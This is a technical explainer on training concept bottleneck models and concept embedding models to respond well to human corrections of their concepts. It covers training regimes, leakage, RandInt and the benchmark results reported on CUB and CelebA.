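# Training concept bottleneck models to be receptive to human intervention

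## Concept bottleneck models and why ordinary training leaves them unprepared for intervention

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. Given an input, such as a photograph of a bird, it first predicts a list of named concepts that a person would recognise, like black wings or a hooked beak. It then predicts the label, here the species, from those concept predictions alone. A person who sees that a concept prediction is wrong can therefore overwrite it and get a new label prediction without retraining the model.

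Systems for recognising faces and animals already used intermediate attributes in 2009, but networks that go straight from pixels to label soon beat them on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea and gave it its present name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their method converts almost any network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss term that pulls each neuron towards its concept label. They also made the first systematic study of what happens when someone corrects a trained model's concept values. One of their tasks was grading knee osteoarthritis from x-rays using ten clinical concepts. A radiologist might notice that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact and change that one value. Supplying the correct values of two concepts cut the model's typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

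### The model and the intervention

A CBM consists of two functions. The concept encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, one per concept. Each score is usually between 0 and 1 and represents the probability that the concept is present. The label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a label, so the whole model computes $f(g(x))$. Training requires examples that have both a label and a full set of concept labels. At test time, the model requires only the input, and its accuracy without intervention is the share of labels it predicts correctly.

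Suppose the encoder gives a bird 0.9 for "hooked beak" and 0.2 for "black wings", and the wings are in fact black. An intervention replaces the 0.2 with 1 and runs $f$ again. The encoder does not run again, and in the basic design the other scores stay as they were. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write the operation with a mask $\mu$ that holds a 1 for every replaced concept and a 0 for every other. For a plain CBM it comes down to

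$$\tilde{c}_i = \mu_i c_i + (1 - \mu_i)\,\hat{c}_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the true value. With a mask of all zeros the model runs on its own scores, and with a mask of all ones $f$ receives only true values. Most practical use falls somewhere in between, since nobody wants to check a hundred concepts per image.

Intervening on a concept bottleneck model means changing a value inside the model, whereas "intervention" has a stricter meaning in causal inference. Koh and colleagues stress that they leave the world itself unchanged. In their example, swelling in the knee does not cause arthritis but predicts it well, so correcting the model's swelling score can still improve the predicted grade. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also distinguishes correcting a predicted concept, such as "dots" on a picture of unmarked skin, from editing the picture so that the concept appears or disappears.

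### Groups, curves, completeness and leakage

Many concepts are mutually exclusive. For example, a wing that is mainly red is not mainly black, so a person who looks at it can determine the values of all the wing-colour concepts at once. Researchers therefore group such concepts and replace the predicted values for the whole group in one step.

An intervention curve plots label accuracy against the number or share of concepts (or concept groups) replaced with correct values. Its left end is the accuracy without intervention, and its rise shows the model's receptiveness, meaning how much the label predictions improve when somebody supplies those values. A model that starts with low accuracy has more room to improve, so a steep rise alone doesn't show that a model is better. The curve also depends on the order of replacement. Some experiments pick concepts at random, while others start with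 the concept whose score is closest to 0.5, where the encoder is least certain. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also summarizes each curve as the area under it divided by its width, which equals the average accuracy over all the steps.

A concept set is complete if it holds all the information needed to predict the label. For example, a set for telling reptiles from other animals is incomplete without a concept like "scales". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls a set complete when $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is close to zero, meaning the input adds almost nothing about the label once the concepts are known. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls a set incomplete when $H(Y \mid C) > 0$, meaning some uncertainty about the label remains once the concepts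 are known. The two definitions differ when labels are noisy, because no image can remove that uncertainty. The first definition is more useful for building models because it counts only the missing information that a better model could recover from the input.

Leakage is information that a concept's representation carries beyond the concept itself. A score of 0.62 and a score of 0.68 both mean "probably black wings", but joint training can turn the difference into a hint about the species. In the notation of Espinosa Zarlenga, a representation $\hat{C}_i$ leaks about the label when $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, and it can leak about another concept in the same way. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. The concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", the images contain neither digit, and the task is to tell odd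 from even. The true concept values are always zero, so they are useless for the task, but the soft scores still help to predict the answer. Leakage can raise accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, but it may do harm at intervention, because overwriting a score also erases the extra information it carried.

### The two benchmark tasks

Most of the experiments on training for intervention use one or both of two image tasks.

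CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, is a dataset for classifying birds into 200 species, with 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images. The original annotations cover 312 attributes and are noisy, with each attribute marked by a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species, which fall into 28 groups. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the resulting set as complete. Because of the vote, all training birds of a species share one concept vector, so the true concept labels contain at most 200 different combinations. The vote also assigns features to photographs that do not show them, such as a striped breast on a bird seen from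 behind. Koh and colleagues used the dataset's notes on visibility to avoid "correcting" a part that the image hides.

The CelebA task uses photographs of celebrities' faces and comes from the 2022 paper that introduced concept embedding models, a kind of CBM that represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. The task combines the dataset's eight most evenly balanced yes-or-no attributes into an eight-digit binary number, which gives 256 classes. Only six of the eight attributes serve as concepts, so knowing all six still leaves four possible classes. Information that distinguishes those four can reach the label predictor only through leakage. The training set has 13,507 small images, and the classes are badly imbalanced. The plain CBMs that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained on it reached only about 24% accuracy without intervention.

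In nearly all of these experiments, a program stands in for the person and replaces the predicted concept score with the label from the dataset. Koh and colleagues called this stand-in an oracle, and it is still the standard test. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces predicted concepts with the dataset's labels, group by group, and plots the curve. Koh and colleagues described their CUB results as optimistic because the oracle never errs and every bird of a species gets the same concept values.

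Real users intervene differently from simulated ones. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people in total, one on fraudulent emails and the other on two species of sparrow. Participants who could edit the model's six concepts changed a wrongly detected one only 22% of the time with the emails and 33% with the sparrows. About a third of them never changed anything. In the expert study of *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the interventions corrected errors, and the rest were other adjustments to the features. An intervention curve from simulated corrections is best read as what the model could gain from a diligent person who is always right.

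### Fitted to scores, corrected with true values

Even with that ideal helper, a CBM may use the help badly. Training usually fits $f$ to the encoder's scores, but an intervention gives it true values, which generally have a different distribution, as Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Training $f$ on true concepts instead moves the mismatch to the case without intervention. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026), which presents a CBM for tracking brain tumours on MRI scans, lists the problem as a known failure mode: the label predictor adapts to the encoder's systematic errors, so correct values move its input away from anything it was fitted to.

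A small invented example shows how a true correction can do damage. A label predictor separates species A from species B by two concepts, red wings and a hooked beak, and both count towards A. The encoder finds wing colour hard, so throughout training its red-wing score $s_1$ stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The beak is easy, and its score $s_2$ ran all the way from 0 to 1. To get any use out of a score that moves so little, training has to give it a large weight, say 20 against 6 for the beak:

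$$z = 20\,(s_1 - 0.5) + 6\,(s_2 - 0.5),$$

with A as the answer when $z$ is positive. In training the wing term never went beyond 2 in either direction, while a clear beak was worth 3, so a clear beak settled the matter.

Suppose the next bird is of species B, with red wings and a straight beak. Its scores are 0.6 and 0, which give $z = 2 - 3 = -1$, so the model correctly answers B. A person then confirms the red wings and sets $s_1$ to 1. This raises the wing term to 10 and $z$ to 7, and the model answers A with a probability of 99.9%. The person was right, and the encoder's score was already on the correct side of the midpoint. But in training that score was never more than 0.1 from the midpoint, and the correction put it 0.5 away, five times as far, so the wing term outweighed the beak term. If $f$ had learned from wing values of 0 and 1, a weight of 4 would have been enough to give the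 same wing term of 2, and $z$ would have stayed at −1 after the correction.

A real label predictor weighs many more concepts, and few scores are confined to such a narrow range. Still, the jump is largest for the concepts the encoder is least sure of, and a sensible person, or a rule that starts with scores near 0.5, will replace those first. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a related effect in a CBM variant that updates the remaining concepts after every intervention. When the replaced concept was very uncertain, the update is large and can move other concepts in the wrong direction.

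Some researchers already limit how far an intervention moves a concept's score. When $f$ takes logits, the unbounded scores that are later converted to probabilities, no particular value means "true". Koh and colleagues therefore set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its training logits and an absent one to the 5th. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the same rule, explicitly to avoid extreme values. This keeps each score within the range seen in training, but it doesn't prevent unfamiliar combinations of scores. Concepts are correlated in the data, and an encoder that mistakes one species for another tends to get several of them wrong at once. If only one is corrected, $f$ receives scores that partly describe one species and partly another. Verghese and colleagues note that this can happen even when the concept set is complete.

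Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute uneven receptiveness to the ordinary training objective, which neither exposes the model to interventions nor rewards it for predicting well after one. A model that predicts poorly after a human corrects its concepts can therefore have the same training loss as one that predicts well.

How often the failure occurs depends on the model. In Koh and colleagues' knee experiments, corrections helped every variant except one, which was trained with so little weight on the concept loss that its scores had drifted away from the concepts. Replacing those scores with true values slightly raised its error. The failure is more likely when the concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga cut CUB down to 22 concepts and found that some CBMs, including a jointly trained one that passes logits to $f$, had intervention curves that did not rise at all. Verghese and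 colleagues studied hybrid CBMs, which give $f$ unnamed features in addition to the concepts. On simulated data with five named concepts and no training for intervention, 84% of the possible orders of correction were harmful. On CUB, with 50 concepts, correcting all of them raised the average loss slightly, by about 0.02, even though every correction was accurate.

The mismatch does not fully explain why some models respond poorly to intervention. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor of their knee model with a single linear layer, interventions became less effective for reasons they could not explain, although accuracy before intervention was about the same. This happened even in the version whose label predictor was trained on true concepts, where correcting every concept causes no distribution shift.

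## Training the label predictor on true concepts, predicted concepts or both

Every CBM training example has concept labels, so a builder can train the label predictor $f$ on either the true concept values or the encoder's scores. Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, which they called independent, sequential and joint. Most later work starts from one of them.

### Three losses

Let $L_Y$ be the loss on the label and $L_C$ the loss on the concepts, added up over all $k$ of them. Independent training fits the two halves of the model separately:

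$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_n L_Y\big(f(c^{(n)}), y^{(n)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_n L_C\big(g(x^{(n)}), c^{(n)}\big).$$

Training $f$ on true concepts requires only pairs of concept labels and class labels, not images. Its training inputs are zeros and ones, in combinations that occur in real examples. On CUB, there are at most 200 such combinations. At test time, unless someone intervenes, $f$ receives the encoder's predictions, which are fractions and sometimes wrong.

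Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits $f$ to its scores:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_n L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(n)})), y^{(n)}\big).$$

Training on predicted concepts lets $f$ adapt to the encoder's weaknesses. If the encoder often confuses grey wings with black ones, $f$ can learn to rely on other concepts. But during training, $f$ receives values near 0 or 1 only where the encoder is confident.

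Joint training fits both parts at once with a weighted sum:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_n \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(n)})), y^{(n)}\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x^{(n)}), c^{(n)}\big) \Big].$$

In joint training, the label loss also changes the encoder, so the concept scores can drift towards whatever helps predict the label, and $f$ learns to rely on that extra information. The weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss limits this drift. A very large $\lambda$ gives sequential training, while a $\lambda$ near zero gives an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for the knee x-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for CUB.

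Independent training is the same as joint training with an intervention on every concept at every step. To see this, apply the intervention mask during joint training. With a mask of all ones, $f$ receives the true values $c$ and the loss for one example becomes

$$L_Y\big(f(c), y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x), c\big).$$

The first term depends only on $f$ and the second only on $g$. The label loss sends no gradient to the encoder, because the copied values do not depend on the image. For any positive $\lambda$, minimising the sum therefore means minimising each term separately, which is independent training. A mask of all zeros gives ordinary joint training. RandInt, in which each concept has a fixed probability of being replaced, lies between the two. The equivalence with independent training holds for CBMs that represent each concept by a single number. In a concept embedding model, $f$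 still receives vectors computed from the image after an intervention, so replacing every concept does not disconnect it from the encoder.

### How the choice changes the intervention curve

On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues measured a typical error of 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint models without intervention, a gap within the variation between random seeds. After they replaced all ten concepts, the independent model had the lowest error. On CUB, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the birds without intervention and the joint model 19.9%, but the independent model gained more from corrections. Choosing the independent model over the joint model on CUB therefore gives up about four percentage points of accuracy without intervention in exchange for greater receptiveness.

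Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the comparison on CUB and found much larger differences. They also built a deliberately incomplete version of CUB with a quarter of the concept groups (7 groups, 22 concepts). In every model $f$ was a single linear layer. They replaced randomly chosen groups and averaged over five seeds. The table gives label accuracy in percent.

| Share of groups replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
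|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 28 groups** | | | | | |
| Independent | 60.25 | 79.96 | 92.19 | 96.97 | 98.97 |
| Sequential | 53.41 | 65.40 | 74.24 | 79.81 | 82.81 |
| Joint, sigmoid scores | 74.95 | 83.18 | 92.28 | 95.73 | 96.42 |
| Joint, logits | 78.16 | 81.76 | 86.37 | 91.18 | 95.03 |
| **7 groups only** | | | | | |
| Independent | 44.82 | 48.16 | 54.35 | 61.92 | 69.54 |
| Sequential | 40.00 | 42.78 | 47.62 | 53.00 | 58.19 |
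| Joint, sigmoid scores | 59.73 | 60.94 | 66.12 | 71.54 | 76.72 |
| Joint, logits | 68.42 | 62.97 | 56.30 | 57.39 | 65.25 |

In the right-hand column for the full concept set, every group has its true value, so the results for the independent and sequential models depend only on $f$, not on the encoder's scores. The independent model identifies almost every bird, so the true values are enough to do this. The sequential model receives the same values but still gets about one bird in six wrong.

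Training $f$ only on predicted values can't be the whole reason, because the joint model with sigmoid scores was trained that way too and reaches 96.42%. But its encoder predicted concepts better, so the scores $f$ received in training were probably closer to the true values. The encoder's mean AUC, the chance that a bird with a feature scores higher than a bird without it, was 93.76%, against 89.85% for the encoder that the other two regimes share.

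Without intervention, sequential training also did worse than independent training, which is surprising because only the sequential $f$ was trained on predicted scores. The seven-point gap may be partly due to chance, since results varied by three to four points between seeds. A frozen encoder also tends to score its training images more accurately than new ones, which would reduce the benefit of training $f$ on its scores.

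The most useful comparison for a builder is between independent training and joint training with sigmoid scores. Before any intervention, the joint model is almost 15 points ahead. The independent model catches up when a person has checked 14 of the 28 groups, and then leads by at most 2.5 points. Few people will answer 14 questions about one photograph, so although the independent model is more receptive, the joint model gives better predictions in this experiment at any realistic amount of help. Koh and colleagues found a smaller starting gap, which would favour independent training more. They used a different encoder and also retrained it on the validation images, so the size of the gap seems to depend a good deal on the encoder. Training time hardly matters for the choice, because the independent and sequential models took less time per epoch than the joint ones but needed more epochs.

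With only 7 groups, the independent model does worse than the joint sigmoid model even after full replacement (69.54% against 76.72%). This is surprising because both label predictors then receive the same zeros and ones, and only the independent one trained on them. Both are linear, so independent training could have found the joint model's weights. The shortfall must come from the optimisation, for example from when training stopped, so training on true values does not guarantee that $f$ makes the best use of them.

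Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) also found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that interventions generally work best after independent training. As a partial remedy for its weakness without intervention, they tried rounding each score to 0 or 1, so that $f$ receives the kind of value it trained on. Rounding raised the error before intervention because it discards the encoder's uncertainty, but the gap closed quickly when they corrected the least certain concepts first.

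The training regime can also affect which concepts are worth checking. One rule that Shin and colleagues tested sets each concept to 0 and to 1 in turn, runs $f$ on both, and picks the concept that should make the label prediction most certain. After sequential training, or joint training that passes logits to $f$, this rule did worse on CUB than choosing at random, plausibly because it relies on $f$ responding well to values it never saw in training. By contrast, *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) reports that its findings on selection rules were similar for independent models and for joint models that pass probabilities to $f$.

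### When correct values lower accuracy

The last row of the table shows the failure most clearly. With 7 groups, the joint model that uses logits is the most accurate of the four without intervention, at 68.42%. Setting half the groups to their correct values lowers its accuracy to 56.30%, and setting all of them brings it back only to 65.25%. The 12-point fall is larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which is six to eight points at every step, but the final three-point shortfall could be chance.

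Interventions on this model follow Koh and colleagues' percentile rule for logits. If $q_i^{95}$ and $q_i^{5}$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of concept $i$'s logits over the training set, the new logit is

$$\tilde{\ell}_i = \mu_i \big( c_i\, q_i^{95} + (1 - c_i)\, q_i^{5} \big) + (1 - \mu_i)\, \hat{\ell}_i.$$

This rule handles common and rare concepts differently. On CUB, a concept is present in about one image in ten on average, so if the encoder ranks the images well, the 95th percentile is a typical value for an image that has the concept. But the rarest of the 112 concepts occur in only 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images. For those, the 95th percentile falls at the border between images with and without the concept, so a person who confirms the concept supplies a borderline value. The 5th percentile has the opposite problem, since it is lower than the logit of a typical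 image without the concept.

Koh and colleagues suspected that these improvised values were partly why their joint model gained less from intervention. They trained a second joint model that passed sigmoid scores to $f$, so that they could set concepts directly to 0 or 1. Intervention worked better, but the error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, perhaps because the sigmoid makes optimisation harder. The full-CUB rows of the table show the same trade-off, with the sigmoid version three points less accurate before intervention and slightly more accurate after it.

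The percentile rule alone can't explain the collapse with 7 groups, because the same kind of model improves steadily with all 28. Leakage is the more likely cause. The 22 concepts do not identify every species, so joint training can improve accuracy by encoding other information about the species in the logits, which an intervention then erases. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' CelebA experiment, which also had an incomplete concept set, the logit model's accuracy fell from 23.87% to 20.02% after they replaced a quarter of the concepts.

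Their measure of leakage estimates how much each concept's representation reveals about the other concepts. On the 7-group task, it was nearly the same for the logit model, which intervention harmed, and the sigmoid model, which intervention helped. This does not settle whether leakage explains the difference, because the measure could miss clues about the species that are unrelated to the other named concepts.

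Shin and colleagues also found that intervention did harm on a medical task. SkinCon has 3,230 images of skin disease with concepts labelled by experts, and the task was to tell benign from malignant using 22 of those concepts. After sequential or joint training, replacing predicted concepts with their correct values raised the average error under every selection rule they tried, including in joint models with sigmoid scores. Trying four values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 5 made no difference. Even where intervention helped, the error was still about 29% with every concept replaced, so these concepts leave out much of what the diagnosis depends on.

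An error in how an intervention is tested can make a sound model look faulty. When a photograph hides a part of the bird, researchers commonly set the concepts for that part to zero, as Koh and colleagues' appendix describes for CUB. But zero means "absent" in the input to $f$, and there is no value for "unknown", so a black tern with hidden wings is entered as a bird without black wings. Shin and colleagues tried this on images whose concepts the encoder had already predicted perfectly. The intervention should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

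The good results on CUB also depend on taking a majority vote on the concept labels within each species. When Shin and colleagues used each photograph's original labels instead, correcting concepts at random or in order of uncertainty did not reduce the error.

### Teacher forcing and scheduled sampling

Training models to produce sequences involves a similar choice. A translation model writes a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that in teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier tokens during training. It can instead receive the tokens it has just predicted. Independent training corresponds to teacher forcing, while sequential and joint training correspond to using the model's own predictions.

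Teacher forcing has the same weakness as independent training. At test time the model doesn't have the correct earlier tokens, so it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed starting training with the true previous token and gradually moving towards using mostly generated ones. This significantly improved results on several tasks and contributed to their winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

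The idea also works in other models that predict in stages, as a CBM does. *SoilNet* (2025) presents a classifier for soil layers whose later stages use the results of earlier ones, such as depth markers. The paper compares using true inputs throughout training with reducing their share to zero over the first five epochs. It warns that too much teacher forcing can make a model depend on correct inputs and perform poorly without them.

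In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its predictions through 33,732 named concepts and additional unnamed ones that it learns by itself. They describe Koh and colleagues' independent training of CBMs as the standard protection against leakage, but argue that a model never trained on its own concept predictions would be unprepared for use. They therefore replace the predicted concept representation with the true one with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.5.

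In a trial on a smaller model, they compared this floor of 0.5 with a floor of zero. Language ability was the same. Another language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words tied to each concept matched its name. The ratings were about 3.7 with the floor of 0.5 and 2.6 with the floor of zero. They show that continued exposure to true values helped the concepts keep their meaning, but they do not measure receptiveness, since nobody corrected a concept in this test. In separate experiments on model size, Madsen and colleagues lowered the probability from 0.5 to zero in a final training phase, and the ratings hardly changed.

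The analogy with sequence models fails in three ways. The most important is that a translation model never receives the correct previous token at test time, so it makes sense to phase out true tokens during training, whereas a CBM has to handle any mixture of true concept values and its own predictions. A schedule that ends with only predicted values would spend the last part of training on the case where nobody intervenes.

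A wrong token can lead to errors in later tokens, and these can build up along the sentence. In a basic CBM, though, the concept scores go through $f$ once, so a wrong concept affects the label but not the other concepts.

Finally, a token that a translation model generates has the same form as a true token, even when it is wrong. But a predicted concept may be a score such as 0.62 where the true value is 1, so switching from predicted to true concepts changes the form of the input as well as its correctness.

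## Replacing predicted concepts at random during training

One way to prepare a CBM for mixtures of true and predicted concepts is to train it on them. RandInt, the simplest version of this, replaces each predicted concept with its true value at every training step with a fixed replacement probability, $p_{\text{int}}$. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced RandInt together with the concept embedding model (CEM). RandInt works well in a CEM but much less well in a plain CBM, because a CEM represents concepts with vectors instead of single scores.

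### Two vectors per concept

For every concept, a CEM computes one vector for the case where the concept is present and another for the case where it is absent. It processes an image in five steps:

1. An image network turns the input into a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers turn $\mathbf{h}$ into the vectors $\mathbf{c}_i^+$ ("present") and $\mathbf{c}_i^-$ ("absent").
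3. A scoring function takes both vectors and computes the probability that the concept is present, $\hat{p}_i = \sigma(W_s[\mathbf{c}_i^+, \mathbf{c}_i^-] + b_s)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. All concepts share the same $W_s$ and $b_s$, which saves parameters.
4. The model mixes the two vectors according to that probability: $\mathbf{m}_i = (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i^- + \hat{p}_i\,\mathbf{c}_i^+$.
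5. The label predictor $f$, a single linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts joined end to end.

On CUB and CelebA, each vector has 16 numbers, so for CUB's 112 concepts $f$ receives 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in a plain CBM. The model is trained jointly, and the concept loss compares each $\hat{p}_i$ with the label for concept $i$.

Suppose that for some image $\mathbf{c}^+ = (2, 0)$, $\mathbf{c}^- = (0, 1)$ and $\hat{p} = 0.1$. The mixture is

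$$0.1\,(2, 0) + 0.9\,(0, 1) = (0.2,\ 0.9),$$

which is close to the "absent" vector. If a person confirms that the concept is present, the intervention sets $\hat{p}$ to 1 and $f$ receives $(2, 0)$. If the person confirms that it is absent, the intervention sets $\hat{p}$ to 0 and $f$ receives $(0, 1)$.

An intervention selects one of the two vectors but changes neither. Both depend on the image, so the "present" vector might be $(2, 0)$ for one bird and $(1.8, 0.3)$ for another, and the difference can contain information about the species that the concepts don't cover. Overwriting a score in a plain CBM erases such information. A CEM keeps any that is in the selected vector, which helps when the concept set is incomplete but also affects how the model responds to wrong corrections and unfamiliar images.

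Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper that a plain CBM is a special case of this design, in which the "present" vector is always the number 1 and the "absent" vector is always 0. The mixture is then $\hat{p}_i$.

### The training rule and its gradients

For one training example, RandInt works as follows:

1. Run the encoder to get both vectors and $\hat{p}_i$ for every concept.
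2. For each concept, draw $r_i$, which is 1 with probability $p_{\text{int}}$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other concepts.
3. Set $\tilde{p}_i = r_i c_i + (1 - r_i)\,\hat{p}_i$, where $c_i$ is the true value.
4. Mix the vectors using $\tilde{p}_i$, run $f$ and compute the label loss.
5. Compute the concept loss from the original $\hat{p}_i$, so that the encoder still learns to predict the concepts that RandInt replaced.
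6. Update the weights, and make new draws for the next example.

At test time the model uses its own probabilities, except where a person intervenes.

The benefit comes from where the label loss sends its gradient, the signal that determines how each part of the model changes. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the label loss with respect to the mixed vector. Suppose again that $\hat{p} = 0.1$ and that the concept is in fact present. The chain rule then gives these direct gradients:

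| Part of the model | Concept not replaced | Concept replaced |
|---|---|---|
| "Present" vector $\mathbf{c}^+$ | $0.1\,\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| "Absent" vector $\mathbf{c}^-$ | $0.9\,\delta$ | $0$ |
| Probability $\hat{p}$ | $\delta \cdot (\mathbf{c}^+ - \mathbf{c}^-)$ | $0$ |

When the model wrongly predicts that a bird lacks a feature and the prediction is not replaced, most of the direct gradient from the label loss goes to the "absent" vector, adjusting it to help identify a bird that has the feature. If a person later corrects the concept, the model switches to the "present" vector, which the label loss has hardly trained on birds like this one. With replacement, the label loss trains only the vector that a correct intervention would select.

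When RandInt does not replace the concept, the label loss can also change $\hat{p}$ (last row of the table), and through it both vectors, in whatever direction helps to predict the species. When RandInt replaces the concept, only the concept loss affects $\hat{p}$. That loss still affects both vectors, because the scoring function takes both as input. The two vectors also share the image network, so an update to one can change the other.

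If the encoder had correctly given the concept a probability of 0.98, the direct gradients without replacement would have been $0.98\,\delta$ and $0.02\,\delta$, almost the same as with replacement. RandInt therefore makes the most difference for concepts that the encoder gets wrong or is unsure about, which are also the concepts a person is most likely to correct.

In the 2022 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt with dropout, a standard training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Dropout discourages a network from relying on any single neuron, and the result resembles an average over many smaller networks with shared weights. Each set of random draws in RandInt likewise defines a different version of the CEM, so $k$ concepts give $2^k$ versions, which is 64 for CelebA and about $5 \times 10^{33}$ for CUB. In each version, some vectors are trained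 on the concept loss alone, and others on both the concept loss and the label loss.

The comparison with dropout describes the sampling well, but dropout removes information, while RandInt replaces a predicted concept with its true value. At test time, dropout scales the neurons so that the full network approximates the average over all the versions of itself, whereas a CEM without intervention is the single version in which every $r_i$ is 0.

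### Results for concept embedding models

The 2022 experiments compared CEMs trained with and without RandInt on CUB and CelebA, using five random seeds. A program replaced randomly chosen concepts with their true values, and on CUB it replaced them in whole groups. The CEMs trained with RandInt were significantly more receptive to these interventions. On CelebA, they also outperformed plain CBMs when the program replaced a large share of the concepts.

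On CUB, where the concept set is complete, plain CBMs other than those trained sequentially tended to respond better to correct interventions than the CEM did. The extra information in a CEM's vectors helps less when the named concepts already determine the species.

The CEMs trained with RandInt were also accurate without intervention. The table gives label accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The plain CBM uses joint training and sigmoid scores. The last row is an ordinary network, trained without concept labels, that is the same size as the CEM.

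| Model | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CEM with RandInt | 77.1 (75.9–78.1) | 30.6 (29.6–31.7) |
| Plain CBM | 73.0 (70.4–76.3) | 25.1 (24.4–25.8) |
| Network without concepts | 73.4 (71.8–74.7) | 26.8 (25.9–27.8) |

RandInt can reduce accuracy without intervention, but the reduction did not cancel the advantage of the CEM design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured it by training CEMs on CUB with different values of $p_{\text{int}}$. As $p_{\text{int}}$ rose, accuracy on the validation images fell slightly, while accuracy after interventions improved by much more. The improvement levelled off at around $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$, so they used that value for all their datasets.

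This is reasonable evidence for 0.25 on CUB, but it comes from one dataset with many concepts and a complete concept set. The best value could differ for a task with few concepts or an incomplete set. Testing other values takes little extra compute, because RandInt needs only a random mask and a multiplication, and it did not noticeably lengthen training. The CEM architecture itself added less than 10% to the time of a training step on CUB and CelebA, and CEMs did not train for a significantly different number of epochs than the other models.

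### Why it does not carry over to plain CBMs

RandInt can be applied to any CBM, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained their other models with it, again with a probability of 0.25. It slightly improved plain CBMs on CUB but hurt them on CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete.

They attribute the CUB result to RandInt becoming more like independent training as $p_{\text{int}}$ approaches 1, since independent training can make a CBM more receptive to interventions. For CelebA, they suggest that RandInt acts like dropout. A plain CBM has no spare capacity in its concept layer, so random replacement may train $f$ to depend less on each concept, which could make interventions less effective.

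A small calculation shows that replacement need not reduce this dependence. Take a single concept that is also the label, a frozen encoder, and a linear label predictor fitted by least squares. The weight on the input $z$ is

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z, c)}{\operatorname{Var}(z)}.$$

Suppose the encoder is calibrated, meaning that of all the images with a score of 0.8, 80% have the concept. Then $\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{p}, c) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat{p})$, and the scores have the same mean as the true values. With RandInt, the top and the bottom of the fraction both become

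$$p_{\text{int}} \operatorname{Var}(c) + (1 - p_{\text{int}}) \operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}),$$

so $w = 1$ for every value of $p_{\text{int}}$. Dropout behaves differently. If it removes the score's deviation from its mean a quarter of the time, and scales up the rest to compensate, the weight falls to 0.75.

If the encoder is badly calibrated, RandInt can make interventions work better by reducing the weight on the concept score $z$. Suppose the encoder always gives 0.6 when the concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent, and half of the images have the concept. Without RandInt, the best predictor is $0.5 + 5(z - 0.5)$. It gives 1 for a score of 0.6, but 3 after a correct intervention sets $z$ to 1. With RandInt at 0.25, the weight falls from 5 to about 1.43, and the prediction after the intervention is 1.21, much closer to the correct value of 1. However, the prediction without intervention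 drops from 1 to 0.64.

The dropout explanation fits better when applied to leakage. On CelebA, a plain CBM can tell apart the four classes that share the same six concepts only through small differences in its concept scores. RandInt replaces a quarter of these scores on average with true values of 0 or 1, which don't contain those differences, so the information becomes less useful to $f$. The encoder is also trained less to provide it, since a replaced concept in a plain CBM sends back no label gradient. In a CEM, the selected vector still receives the whole gradient $\delta$, so it can still be trained to encode attributes that the concepts don't cover.

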